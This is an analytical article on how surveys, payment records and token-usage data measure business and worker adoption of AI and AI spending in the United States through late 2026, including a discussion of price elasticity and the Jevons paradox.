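The survey's continuous record of AI use at large firms ends in autumn 2025. Conversable Economist (2025), an economics blog, suggested from figures updated in November that use at the biggest firms had leveled off or fallen slightly over about six months. But the federal government shut down that autumn, and the survey has no data for 6 October to 16 November. The Bureau was asking a different question when the survey resumed.

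### From "goods or services" to "any of its business functions"

Until the shutdown, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". From 17 November 2025, it asked about use "in any of its business functions". A bakery that used ChatGPT to write its advertisements should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

Bonney and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the question's deliberately narrow wording might miss incidental uses of AI, but argued that the uses it did capture were more direct and significant. The Bureau had tested the question on businesses in the summer of 2023 and found that most understood it. The most common difficulty was deciding what counted as AI.

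Ramp quoted the Bureau's explanation of the change, which described a more basic problem found in later interviews. Some respondents didn't think of their business as producing goods or services, so they assumed the question didn't apply to them. Others answered no but later in the interview described using AI for hiring, accounting, project management or research, or through features built into their software. Their "no" was a correct answer to the question, but it didn't mean that their firm didn't use AI.

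The measured rate jumped from 10% in September to 17.3% in November. A question about production can miss many firms that use AI, as European data show. Only about 21% of EU firms that use AI use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). American firms were similar. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on extra questions the Bureau asked that winter, 52% of the firms using AI used it in sales and marketing, and production was among the least common uses.

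The old wording may have affected other results too. In the 2024 paper, firms' most common reason for not planning to use AI was that it didn't apply to their business. Some may have meant only that it didn't apply to what they made.

#### What the change cost

The new question is better, but switching to it ended the only official series covering the first two years of the ChatGPT boom. Ramp's Ara Kharazian spoke to a Census economist who had opposed the switch for this reason.

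Multiplying the old figures by about 1.7, the ratio of 17.3% to 10%, would not make them comparable with the new ones. In Allen's breakdown by industry, the rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, so the right multiplier depends on the industry, and an overall multiplier would depend on which industries were adopting AI at the time. Some of the rise must also be real growth between September and November. A chart that runs from 10% in September 2025 to 25% a year later therefore combines the effect of the rewording with a year of growth, with no way to separate them.

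Ramp's adoption rate fell in September 2025, recovered in October and was flat in November. The Census Bureau's survey had a six-week gap and introduced a new question during those months, so its results can neither confirm nor contradict that pause.

### Faster growth in 2026

The new series has climbed steadily. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from the health care consultancy Kent Applied, gives national rates of 17.3% for the two weeks ending 16 November 2025, 22.4% for those ending 9 August 2026 and 24.6% for those ending 4 October. Averaging six consecutive surveys includes each of the six panels once and removes much of the noise.

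| Average of six surveys, to | Firms using AI | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | — |
| 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | +1.0 |
| 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | +1.9 |
| 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | +2.5 |

Growth sped up in each period, so the survey shows no slowdown in the second half of 2026, even in August, when Ramp's rate rose by only 0.4 points. The Census rate rose from 21.8% to 23.8% between the readings for 26 July and 6 September. With 20,000 responses per survey, that is nearly five standard errors.

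The Bureau changed its sample again at the end of July 2026, so the last row of the table comes entirely from new firms. This time the changeover left no visible mark. The last reading from the old sample was 21.5% and the first from the new one was 21.8%, after which the rate kept rising within the new sample. (This also weakens the idea that the change of sample caused the dip a year earlier, though faster growth in 2026 could have hidden a small effect.)

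Part of the acceleration came from very small firms. Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Fewer than 20% of firms with one to four employees were using AI that spring. The programmer Simon Willison calculated from the Bureau's files that their average rate of use was 23.3% by early October (*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). Such firms make up about 57% of all American firms with employees, so the national rate can hardly rise quickly unless theirs does.

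AI use kept growing at large firms too. Willison updated Slok's chart from the Bureau's data and found that use at firms with 250 or more employees had risen from around 30% in February to 40.7% in October. It was 33.5% among firms with 100 to 249 employees and 27.9% among those with 50 to 99. If large companies were using AI less in the summer of 2025, their use was rising again by 2026.

Businesses had predicted much of this growth. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis study reported by TechInformed. Their early forecasts were less accurate. In 2023, firms expected AI use to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%.

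The Bureau changed the survey's wording again on 19 October 2026. To comply with an executive order, the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining that this was formerly called AI. The Bureau also replaced examples such as machine learning with uses such as marketing, coding and customer service. The rate was 24.2% in the first survey with the new wording and 25.0% in the second, for the two weeks to 1 November. The initial fall of 0.4 points is about one standard error, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people. But the better examples might have reminded some respondents of uses they had forgotten while the odd name put others off, and two readings can't rule out that these effects canceled out.

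### Why Ramp's figure is more than twice as high

Ramp's adoption rate was 55.9% in September 2026, when the Census rate was about 24%. Kharazian had been arguing since 2025 that the official number was too low, and in August 2025 blamed its reliance on survey answers. In January 2026, after the Census Bureau changed its question, Ramp claimed vindication in a post. It argued that "goods and services" was economists' jargon, that a software company could hardly know how to answer, and that the wording left out finance, sales and customer service, where firms use AI heavily.

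Ramp was right about the survey's question, but it exaggerated in writing that official estimates had been stuck between 3% and 9%, since a rise from 3% to 9% is a tripling. In September 2025, Ramp's rate was 43.8% and the survey's was 10%. The new question added about seven points to the survey's rate, which closed only about a fifth of the gap.

#### Definitions and respondents

Ramp and the Bureau define adoption differently, but only some of the differences could help explain why the Census figure is lower. The survey counts free chatbots and AI built into other software, which Ramp misses, and this should make the Census figure higher. However, Ramp counts a company as an adopter even if it has only one idle chatbot subscription, while the survey asks about actual use in the previous two weeks. Allen suggested that respondents may take the question to mean fairly substantial use.

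The person answering the survey may not know the answer. In the Bureau's tests, some respondents worked in accounting or finance and weren't familiar with their company's technical plans. About 10% to 11% of respondents in late 2025 chose "do not know", and the Bureau includes them in the total. Excluding them would raise October's figure from 24.6% to between 27% and 28%.

Some respondents probably answer no because their company has no AI project, even though its staff use chatbots. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks at 23% of firms. If that ratio still held in October 2026, workers would have been using AI for their tasks at about 31% of firms.

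The St. Louis Fed economists estimated American AI use from the pattern in Europe, where about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. They applied that pattern to the roughly 7% of American firms that used AI in production in early 2025 and got 34% for any purpose. For the 10% that did so that autumn, they got 45.4%. The BTOS measured 17%. The economists suspect that the BTOS still misses a lot of AI use, because it has one general question, while the European survey has a question about each of eight AI technologies.

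That may be so, but the European ratio could also be the wrong one. An American law firm or advertising agency that drafts documents with AI could reasonably say it was using AI to produce services. If many did, the old American question already counted uses that European firms would report under another heading, and multiplying by five counts them again.

The projection of 45.4% is still the best argument for Ramp's number, because it almost matches the 44.8% that Ramp reported for October 2025. But the projection covers all use, free or paid, while Ramp's rate covers only firms that pay. If 45% of American firms used AI that autumn and some of them used only free tools, then fewer than 45% were paying. So even on the assumption most favorable to Ramp, its customers were more likely to pay for AI than American firms in general.

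#### Unusual customers

Firm size can't be the main reason Ramp's adoption rate is higher than the Census Bureau's, even though most American firms are tiny and Ramp's customers are larger. Half of Ramp's customers with 24 or fewer employees paid for AI in September 2026. In the Census survey, even firms with 250 or more employees had reached only 40.7%, so no reweighting by size could raise the survey's overall rate to Ramp's level.

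Industry doesn't explain the gap either. The survey found AI use at 39.7% of information firms, 33.9% of finance and insurance firms and about 14% of retailers in the spring of 2026. Ramp's rates for September were 79.9%, 73.7% and 49.9%. The industries rank in the same order in both sources, but Ramp's rate is about twice the survey's in information and more than three times as high in retail. The figures come from different months, but the months are too close together to account for differences that large.

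A similar dispute arose over a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that 72% of firms used AI when the Census figure was about 9%. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites researchers who traced the difference to McKinsey's use of a convenience sample with too many large corporations.

JPMorganChase's bank records show that 26.1% of small businesses with employees had paid for AI by December 2025, though some had since stopped. That is about eight points above the survey's rate that winter and about 20 points below Ramp's 46.6%. The survey probably still undercounts AI use by several points, perhaps more, but the bank's figure suggests that most of the gap between the survey and Ramp exists because businesses that choose Ramp are unusually likely to pay for AI.

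## What surveys of workers and executives show

Surveys of workers or senior executives show far more AI use than the Census Bureau's survey of firms, the BTOS. Allen compared three surveys for the end of 2025. In the BTOS, 18% of firms were using AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), 41% of the workforce was using generative AI (which produces text, images, audio or video) for work. Executives' answers in the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU) implied that 78% of workers were at firms that used AI and 54% were at firms that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

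### Who answers, and what they answer

The RPS is a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Those with jobs answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" About 5,000 people take part each time, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). Participants belong to a commercial panel whose 15 million members earn small rewards for completing surveys. The panel isn't a random sample of Americans, so the economists invite a mix that matches the population on age, education, income and other traits. They then weight the answers to match a large government survey.

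Weighting can't correct for every difference, since people who join online panels may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education. Bick and colleagues point out that the RPS figures for ChatGPT use closely match those from other surveys, including one that recruited people by postal address and reached some without internet access. The match is reassuring, but the other surveys date from 2024.

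The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), a monthly survey of executives. In November 2025, 1,032 executives marked which AI technologies their firms used, from a list that included robotics and autonomous vehicles as well as text generation. A factory with robots and no chatbot could therefore count as using AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that recruiters for the SBU and similar surveys abroad phone executives at randomly chosen firms with at least ten employees. Most American firms are smaller than that, so they are left out.

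### Counting firms or counting workers

The BTOS figure is firm-weighted and the SBU figure is employment-weighted, and the two methods can give very different rates. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 5 employees each and 10 firms with 500 each. If nine of the small firms and eight of the large ones use AI, the firm-weighted rate is 17%. Those 17 firms employ 4,045 of the economy's 5,450 workers, so the employment-weighted rate is 74%.

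Weighting also affects whether growth seems to have slowed. If nine more small firms start using AI, the firm-weighted rate rises from 17% to 26%, while the employment-weighted rate rises by less than a point. If one more large firm starts instead, the firm-weighted rate rises by one point and the employment-weighted rate by nine. Ramp's adoption rate is firm-weighted, so it could stall while AI spread quickly among big employers.

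The American economy is nearly as lopsided as the example. By Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers. Allen thought the three surveys probably disagreed mostly because they used different samples and counted different things.

Weighting by employment explains only 14 points of the 60-point gap between the Census Bureau's BTOS and the SBU. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives the BTOS result as 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment. Most of the remaining 46 points must come from differences in the questions, in who answers them, or in which firms agree to take part. The SBU's broad list of technologies is one likely cause, but it can't be the only one, because even the SBU's figure for language models alone is 22 points above the BTOS figure for AI of any kind.

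The RPS is also hard to reconcile with the Census Bureau's survey. In the Census data, firms where workers use AI for their tasks employ 41% of workers. The RPS found that 41% of all workers use AI. For both figures to be right, everyone at those firms would have to use AI and nobody anywhere else could. The RPS also covers government employees, whom the Census Bureau leaves out, but that can't explain the discrepancy, because use within a workplace is rarely universal. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow", with rates above 20% in four out of five detailed occupations but above 70% in only one in six.

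So either the people who answer surveys for their firms miss much of what their colleagues do, or the RPS oversamples AI users, or both. Business surveys by the Richmond Fed in December 2025 provide some evidence for the first explanation. They found that firms were giving employees access to AI tools more often than they were building AI into their operations. A manager at a firm that only provides access could easily answer that the business doesn't use AI.

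### Did workers' use of AI slow down?

Workers' use of generative AI fell once, late in 2024, and then rose for six quarters in a row. The RPS figures below come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The last two columns come from the polling company Gallup, which published its latest results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Quarter | Use generative AI for their job (RPS) | Change, in points | Use AI at work a few times a week or more | Say their employer has integrated AI |
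|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 33.3% | — | — | — |
| Q4 2024 | 31.0% | −2.3 | — | — |
| Q1 2025 | 32.7% | +1.7 | — | — |
| Q2 2025 | 35.1% | +2.3 | — | — |
| Q3 2025 | 37.4% | +2.3 | 23% (implied) | — |
| Q4 2025 | 40.7% | +3.4 | 26% | 38% |
| Q1 2026 | 43.4% | +2.7 | 28% | 41% |
| Q2 2026 | 45.2% | +1.8 | 30% | 47% |
| Q3 2026 | — | — | 32% | 49% |

The RPS gains shrank from 3.4 points to 2.7 and then 1.8, but chance could easily produce a drop of that size. Each round has only about 3,500 employed respondents, so the change between two rounds has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, and the difference between the gains of 3.4 and 1.8 points has a standard error of about 1.7. Over longer stretches, growth sped up. The share rose 1.8 points from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, and 7.8 points over the same period a year later.

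The RPS can't show whether AI adoption among workers leveled off in the spring of 2025, as it did among Ramp's customers. That plateau lasted about two months, and a quarterly survey can miss one that short.

Between August and November 2025, the share of workers using generative AI rose 3.4 percentage points, the largest gain in the series and nearly three standard errors. Ramp's adoption rate rose by about half a point over the same months and was flat in November. The two results would be compatible even if Ramp's customers were typical, because companies that were already paying may have bought more seats, and other workers may have started with free tools. The leveling off in Ramp's data that autumn was therefore not a sign that American workers had lost interest.

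The share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week also rose, from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* (2026). These workers made up about 87% of everyone who used it at work, a slightly larger share than at the start of the period.

#### Gallup's figures for the summer of 2026

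Gallup's survey is more useful for studying the 2026 slowdown because it has a reading for August. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling, and its February 2026 survey had 23,717 respondents, several times as many as a round of the RPS. With samples of that size, a two-percentage-point change is more than four standard errors.

Frequent use (a few times a week or more) rose two percentage points between May and August 2026, as it had in each of the two previous quarters. Daily use rose from 15% to 16%. These figures show no slowdown, though three months is a long interval for judging a single weak month in Ramp's data.

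Gallup's broadest measure, which counts anyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year, has moved less. It was flat in the fourth quarter of 2025, when the RPS had its best quarter, then reached about half of workers in February, 52% in May and 53% in August. A worker who goes from using AI a few times a year to using it weekly doesn't change Gallup's total, but becomes more likely to answer yes to the RPS question about using AI for the job. That might explain why the two surveys' results seemed to conflict. Gallup's total could also level off while AI use at work continued to grow.

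Employers' adoption of AI did slow, according to their workers. The share of workers who say their employer has integrated AI rose six percentage points in the second quarter of 2026 and two in the third. But the six-point gain was the exception, since the gain before it was three.

Kemp (2026), in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, argued that the jump reflected real adoption and not just greater awareness, because the share of workers who didn't know had stayed at one in five. This is decent evidence but not conclusive. Some workers who used to answer no, wrongly, may have since found out about tools their employer already had, and they would move from "no" to "yes" without passing through "don't know". (Gallup added the "don't know" option in the third quarter of 2025, so earlier figures for employers aren't comparable.)

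Gallup's page also describes the 49% as a share of "U.S. organizations", but it is a share of employees. Big employers dominate that figure, so the share of organizations is probably much lower.

### Executives' answers over time

The SBU's 78% figure can't show a trend because, according to Allen, the survey had asked its AI questions only once. Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat the questions every six months, starting between May and July 2026.

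In March 2026, executives in the SBU reported that their firms had spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026 (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*). These totals include hardware, training and IT support as well as subscriptions. A few heavy spenders account for much of the average, and more than half of the firms expected to spend $200 or less per employee in 2026.

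Two regional Federal Reserve banks have repeatedly asked about AI use, with different results. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports on firms in New York and northern New Jersey, which answer the same question every August. The share of service firms using AI rose from 25% in 2024 to 40% in 2025 and 61% in 2026. Among manufacturers, it rose from 16% to 26% to 51%. Both groups gained more in the second year than in the first, so their adoption sped up during the period when Ramp reported a plateau and a slowdown.

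AI adoption seemed to stop growing in Texas. Two-thirds of the firms in the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026) were using AI in May 2026, the same share as in December 2025, though up from 59% a year earlier. Taken alone, this is a better example of a plateau than anything in Ramp's data for those months.

But only 313 executives answered. If the December sample was about as large and the two samples were independent, the change between them has a standard error of nearly four percentage points. AI use among Texas firms had risen about eight points in a year, or four every six months, so the survey could easily have missed another half-year of growth at that rate. Many of the same firms probably answer each time, which would make the comparison somewhat more precise. Use rose from 55.1% to 56.8% among manufacturers and fell from 69.4% to 69.2% among service firms, but both changes are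 far too small to mean anything in groups of this size.

Executives' answers may also reflect what they think they ought to be doing. Allen suggested that people once had reason to hide AI use, when companies were worried about security, and that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report it. A constant bias would affect the reported level of AI use but not the trend. If the pressure has grown, some of the increase in New York reflects a change in how executives describe their firms.

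### Why 88% can no longer show a slowdown

The highest figures come from global business surveys. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics, reports that 88% of surveyed organizations used AI in 2025 and 70% used generative AI in at least one business function. McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* also reports 88%, based on a survey of 1,993 people in the summer of 2025.

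A year later, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at 89%. The one-point increase looks like a plateau after a rise of 10 points or more the year before.

The slowdown is mostly due to how few organizations are left to adopt AI. If a quarter of those that don't yet use it take it up each year, adoption rises by 15 points when 40% already use it but by only three when 88% do, even though the remaining organizations are just as willing as before. With samples of 1,993 and 1,719 people, the change has a standard error of about one point. That is precise enough to detect a three-point gain, but not to reliably distinguish it from the one-point gain the survey recorded. Since at most 11 points of growth remain, yearly gains have to shrink whether or not organizations lose interest.

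The figure is so high partly because McKinsey counts any organization that regularly uses AI in at least one function, such as marketing or IT, and a company with 50,000 employees will usually have someone who does. More than a third of the respondents whose company size Tinkoff and colleagues give worked for organizations with revenue of at least $1 billion a year. In 2017, when the rate was 20%, McKinsey counted only organizations that used AI in a core part of their business or at scale, so the rise to 88% reflects both growth and a looser definition.

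Stricter measures of AI adoption, which had more room to change, showed increases between the 2025 and 2026 surveys that the headline rate did not. Among organizations using AI, the share that had begun scaling it across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%. The share of organizations using it in three or more functions rose from 51% to 56%.

### What people report and what they pay for

Surveys can include firms that use only free AI tools, which Ramp's data would miss. In the New York Fed survey, about three-quarters of service firms and more than 90% of manufacturers described their AI investment as minimal to modest, a range that begins with free tools.

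Workers can also report AI use that their employers haven't arranged or don't know about. In August 2026, 53% of workers used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 49% said their employer had integrated it. So at least 4% of workers used AI while unaware of any integration by their employer. The true share is surely higher, because many people at companies with AI tools don't use them. This use isn't necessarily unapproved, since some employers may have adopted AI without telling everyone.

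Allen cited surveys from 2023 and 2024 that found employees using AI without their managers' knowledge or approval. But because so many executives now report AI use at their firms, Allen doubted that such use still explained much of the difference between surveys. That reasoning works for the SBU but not for the BTOS, where more than three-quarters of firms still don't report using AI and plenty of use could go unnoticed.

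Payment records are better than surveys for things that people don't know or don't remember. One in five employees can't say whether their employer has integrated AI, while an invoice lists the seller, the amount and the date. Ramp could detect a gain of 0.4 points in one month, which none of these surveys could have done. Its records also don't depend on whether executives feel pressure to look modern, although a company under that pressure might buy subscriptions that nobody uses.

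None of these sources shows how much of the growth in workers' use in late 2025 came from free tools and how much from extra seats at companies that were already paying. Researchers could find out by asking workers who pays for the AI they use.

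## Whether spending and use have leveled off

Ramp's adoption rate stays the same when a firm that already pays for AI buys more of it. When Ramp rebuilt the index in June 2026, it shifted its focus to intensity, meaning how much a paying firm uses or spends. Its reason was that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". That was an exaggeration, since Ramp had just reported a rate of 50.6% for April. The shift was still sensible, because spending can grow a lot at firms already counted as adopters. By October, Kharazian was writing in Ramp's monthly letter that he sometimes questioned the value of the adoption rate.

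### What paying firms spend

The new measure divides a firm's monthly AI spending by its number of employees, and covers only firms that pay for AI. In October 2026 the median paying firm spent $16.32 per employee, according to Ramp. The median was $801 among the top 10% of these firms and about $10,200 among the top 1%. At those rates, a year's spending would be about $196 per employee at the median firm and $122,000 in the top 1%. Roytburg reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang thought a $500,000 engineer should use $250,000 in tokens each year, about twice the top 1% figure.

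About 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic comes from 1% of businesses, a higher concentration than in any other software category Ramp tracks, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). If those businesses cut their spending by 10%, all the others together would have to spend 40% more to keep the total from falling. The article also cites an estimate by the data company YipitData that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers produced 46% of its revenue in August 2026, up from 25% a year earlier.

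Some of the biggest customers resell AI as part of their own products. Freedom Bunker, citing VentureBeat, reported that the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot accounted for roughly $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion in annualized revenue in 2025. When Cursor buys tokens, programmers at many other companies use them, so payments are more concentrated than use.

The firms that spend the most per employee aren't necessarily the firms that spend the most in total. A five-person startup spending $10,000 a month per person pays $50,000 a month, while a company of 2,000 spending $100 per person pays $200,000. Ramp treats the two groups as nearly the same, and they probably overlap heavily, since both consist largely of venture-backed technology companies. But a change in spending per employee among the top 1% doesn't directly measure a change in AI companies' revenue.

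Spending at the typical firm hasn't leveled off. The median rose 6.5% in September, from $14.74 to $15.70 per employee, and another 6% in October, a pace that would double it in a year. Ramp described growth at the median firm as "relatively sluggish", which is fair in dollars, since October's gain was 93 cents per employee. In percentage terms, though, the median grew several times as fast as total AI spending. It rose even though new adopters, who usually start small, pull it down.

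### The August fall and the autumn standstill

Ramp's figures for the top 1% have changed so much that a reader can find three different values for July 2026.

| Month described | Top 1%, as first published | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | $7,449 (June) | — |
| July 2026 | about $7,400 (August) | $7,976 (September), $9,873 (October) |
| August 2026 | $7,205 (September) | $8,568 (October) |
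| September 2026 | $9,568 (October) | $9,347 (November) |
| October 2026 | $10,199 (November) | — |

The 9.7% fall that Ramp first reported for August came from comparing a revised July figure with an unrevised August one. Ramp had already raised the July figure to include late transactions, but August's late transactions had not yet come in. Between the first published figures for each month, the fall was only about 2.6%, so most of the reported decline could have been due to transactions not yet recorded.

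The next version ruled that out by adding new AI vendors to the estimates for every month, which raised July to $9,873 and August to $8,568. The fall was then 13.2%, larger than Ramp had first reported. August had 21 working days in the United States and July had 22, which could explain up to a third of the fall. The group is also small. If 55.2% of 85,000 firms pay for AI, the top 1% of those is about 470 firms, and a few dozen changing their spending can move the median.

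The best available figures show that the fall was real but short. Spending per employee rose 11.7% in September and 9% in October, to a new high. This partly supports the research firm SemiAnalysis, which had estimated that the heaviest customers were at very little risk of cutting their API spending in 2026, although they did cut it for one month.

Total token spending recovered less convincingly. Ramp recorded almost no growth in August or September. In early October spending passed its August peak by 1.5%, and for all of October AI spending was 1.65% above September's. Ramp called this a new peak but doesn't mention adjusting for the length of the month. October had 22 working days and September 21, so if all AI spending followed working days, spending per working day fell by about 3%. Subscriptions don't follow working days, so the true fall was smaller, but spending per calendar day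 was still down 1.6%.

In September, Ramp suggested that engineers' August holidays might be partly responsible for the standstill. In October, it said the slowdown was clearly not seasonal, because token volumes had kept rising while spending stalled. The rising volumes show that firms were still increasing their use of AI and that falling prices were holding down spending, but they don't quite rule out a holiday effect, since volumes might have risen even faster without one.

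### Separating price from quantity

In Ramp's data, token volume rose 37.1% between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October 2026, but token spending rose only 8.9% because the average price fell about 21%.

Economists describe how strongly buyers respond to a price with the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which volume rises when the price falls by 1%. For large changes it is safer to use logarithms, which treat a halving and a doubling as equal and opposite. With *P* for price and *Q* for volume, the elasticity is

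−ln(*Q*₂ / *Q*₁) / ln(*P*₂ / *P*₁) = −ln(1.371) / ln(0.794) ≈ 1.4

Spending rises after a price cut only if the elasticity is above 1. If the price halves and the elasticity is 0.5, volume rises 41% and spending falls 29%. With an elasticity of 1, volume doubles and spending stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.4, volume rises to 2.6 times its old level and spending grows 32%. Goldman Sachs similarly wrote in September that growth in token demand would have to outpace falling prices for AI investment to keep growing.

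The elasticity of 1.4 is sensitive to the choice of weeks. The comparison starts in late September, when OpenAI's average price was at a high point of 80 cents per million tokens, compared with 48 cents in early September and 46 cents in late October. The elasticity is also sensitive to the choice of price. Ramp's published price for OpenAI and Anthropic combined fell 26.8% between the same two weeks, not 21%, which would make the elasticity about 1.0. The two companies took about 96% of token spending, so the two figures for the price drop should nearly agree, and Ramp doesn't explain why they don't.

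#### Why a trend is not a response

Even with perfect data, the elasticity of 1.4 would not measure the effect of a price cut, because the calculation treats all the growth in volume as a response to lower prices. Firms would have used more tokens anyway as models improved and employees found new uses for them. If volume would have grown 8.9% in those four weeks at unchanged prices, the true elasticity is 1. If it would have grown more than that, the elasticity is below 1, and the price cuts reduced spending.

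The 8.9% threshold is low compared with the growth in Ramp's data. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that volume rose about 85-fold between January 2025 and mid-November 2026, which works out to around 20% every four weeks. Falling prices caused some of that growth, but if even half of it would have happened without them, elasticity is more likely to be below 1.

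Price alone also poorly explains the two main vendors' results. OpenAI's average price fell 42.4% between late September and late October, and Anthropic's fell 15.7%. If price were the main influence, OpenAI's volume should have grown faster than Anthropic's. Based on Ramp's market shares, OpenAI's volume rose about 27% and Anthropic's about 46%. Spending on OpenAI's tokens fell by about 14%, while spending on Anthropic's rose 28%. Something other than price, perhaps the quality of the models, must have mattered a great deal.

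The average price can also fall without any vendor cutting prices. Suppose a firm buys 100 million tokens at $5 per million and another 100 million at $1, for an average of $3. If it moves half of its expensive work to the cheaper model, the average drops to $2, although neither model's price nor the total volume has changed. Kharazian told Roytburg that companies were shifting work to cheaper models. Consistent with this, the most advanced models' share of tokens in Ramp's data fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September.

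Kharazian later put much less weight on it. In IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, he said "People are still buying the Ferrari" and added that the Ferrari was getting very cheap. The most advanced models accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7%. These are shares of dollars, while the earlier figures were shares of tokens, so both accounts could be right.

When a program repeatedly sends a model the same long text, the vendor can store it as cached tokens and charge up to 90% less for repeated use. AI agents resend text constantly, so more use of agents also lowers the average price. In that case, the growth in volume causes the fall in price, rather than the other way around.

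#### Who is in the token data

The token figures cover only users of Ramp's software for managing AI costs, who aren't representative of companies in general. Ramp says there are more than 1,600 of them, compared with over 85,000 firms in the adoption data. They lean toward technology, so their token volume probably grew faster than other companies' did. They also chose a product that Ramp says saves them about 10% a month, partly by moving work to cheaper models, so their spending may have slowed more than other companies' did. If new firms joined during the month, they added to both volume and spending even if no firm used more AI. Ramp doesn't say in its published descriptions whether it compares the same firms over time.

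### Did cheaper tokens stop raising spending?

Until the summer of 2026, most commentators thought that falling token prices would keep increasing total spending. In the spring, Kharazian listed confident predictions about AI that had turned out to be wrong, including one that AI would become a commodity and spending would level off as token prices fell toward zero. Monthly token spending had instead grown 13-fold since January 2025, according to Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026). In June, Apollo's Torsten Slok told Fortune (2026) that the AI market was showing "Jevons paradox in action", because token prices had fallen more than 90% since 2023 while spending had doubled in about half a year.

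The paradox is named after William Stanley Jevons, an English economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper power. In the AI version, customers use so many more tokens when prices fall that their total spending rises.

Eric Glyman, Ramp's co-chief executive, said in an interview released on 18 November that the paradox had broken over the previous two months. He attributed this to models now being clever enough for much of what businesses want. Accounting, for example, might not benefit from a model far more intelligent than the work requires. He said the change might be temporary and that "maybe we're at like a local maxima for now", as Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026) reported.

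Glyman was right that spending had stalled while prices fell. His explanation fits less well, because volumes kept growing fast. A company whose model is already good enough for its accounting may refuse to pay extra for a smarter one, but that doesn't explain why it would buy a third more tokens in a month. Kharazian's explanation, that competition was forcing OpenAI and Anthropic to cut prices, accounts for both the stalled spending and the growing volumes.

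Ramp's newer weekly figures were already weakening the claim when the interview came out. In the week ending 15 November, token spending was 12% higher than a month earlier and volume was 27.2% higher. The same calculation as before gives an elasticity of about 1.9. Comparing two weeks provides only limited evidence, and the jump from 1.4 to 1.9 within a month is another sign that these estimates are unstable.

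#### What OpenRouter's customers did

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many AI models, provides a second set of data. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, took OpenRouter's latest figures to mean that spending was flat and the elasticity was falling "ever closer to zero". These two claims conflict, because flat spending implies an elasticity near 1. If the elasticity were near zero, spending would be falling almost as fast as prices.

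An OpenAI discount in the summer of 2026 gives better evidence of how customers respond to price, because it had clear start and end dates and one model stayed at its normal price for comparison. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenAI cut the prices of its Terra and Luna models but not of Sol. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose to 5.6 times its earlier level for Terra and 13.8 times for Luna, but by only a tenth for Sol. Developers do respond strongly to price, but most of the share OpenAI gained came from other companies' models. If customers are mainly switching, the discount adds little to total use.

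Lisk (2026), in a study published by New York University's business school, used 27 weeks of OpenRouter data to model how customers choose among AI products. The average price elasticity for a single product was about 0.78. Customers can avoid a price rise on one product more easily than a rise on all of them, so demand for AI as a whole should respond even less to price. If that is right, a general price cut lowers total spending, and the growth of recent years came from better models and new uses. However, the model covers only one sales channel, and Lisk had to assume the size of the wider market. The result is also hard to reconcile with a 13.8-fold jump during a discount.

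#### Tunguz's case for both sides

Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, compared AI with lighting and copper. Lighting became so cheap that revenue stayed flat relative to the economy, even though volume rose 25,000-fold. Total spending on copper grew along with its use. Tunguz thought there was evidence for both patterns in AI.

Tunguz found that volume in Ramp's data had risen 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold, and calculated an elasticity of 4.3 using a published price that fell 43%. But the increases in volume and spending imply that the average price fell 58%, which gives an elasticity of 2.8.

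| Source of the estimate | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Ramp, late September to late October 2026 | 1.4, or 1.0 with Ramp's published price |
| Ramp, mid-October to mid-November 2026 | 1.9 |
| Tunguz, from Ramp's data | 4.3, or 2.8 from volume and spending |
| Tunguz, from OpenRouter's data | 6.8 |
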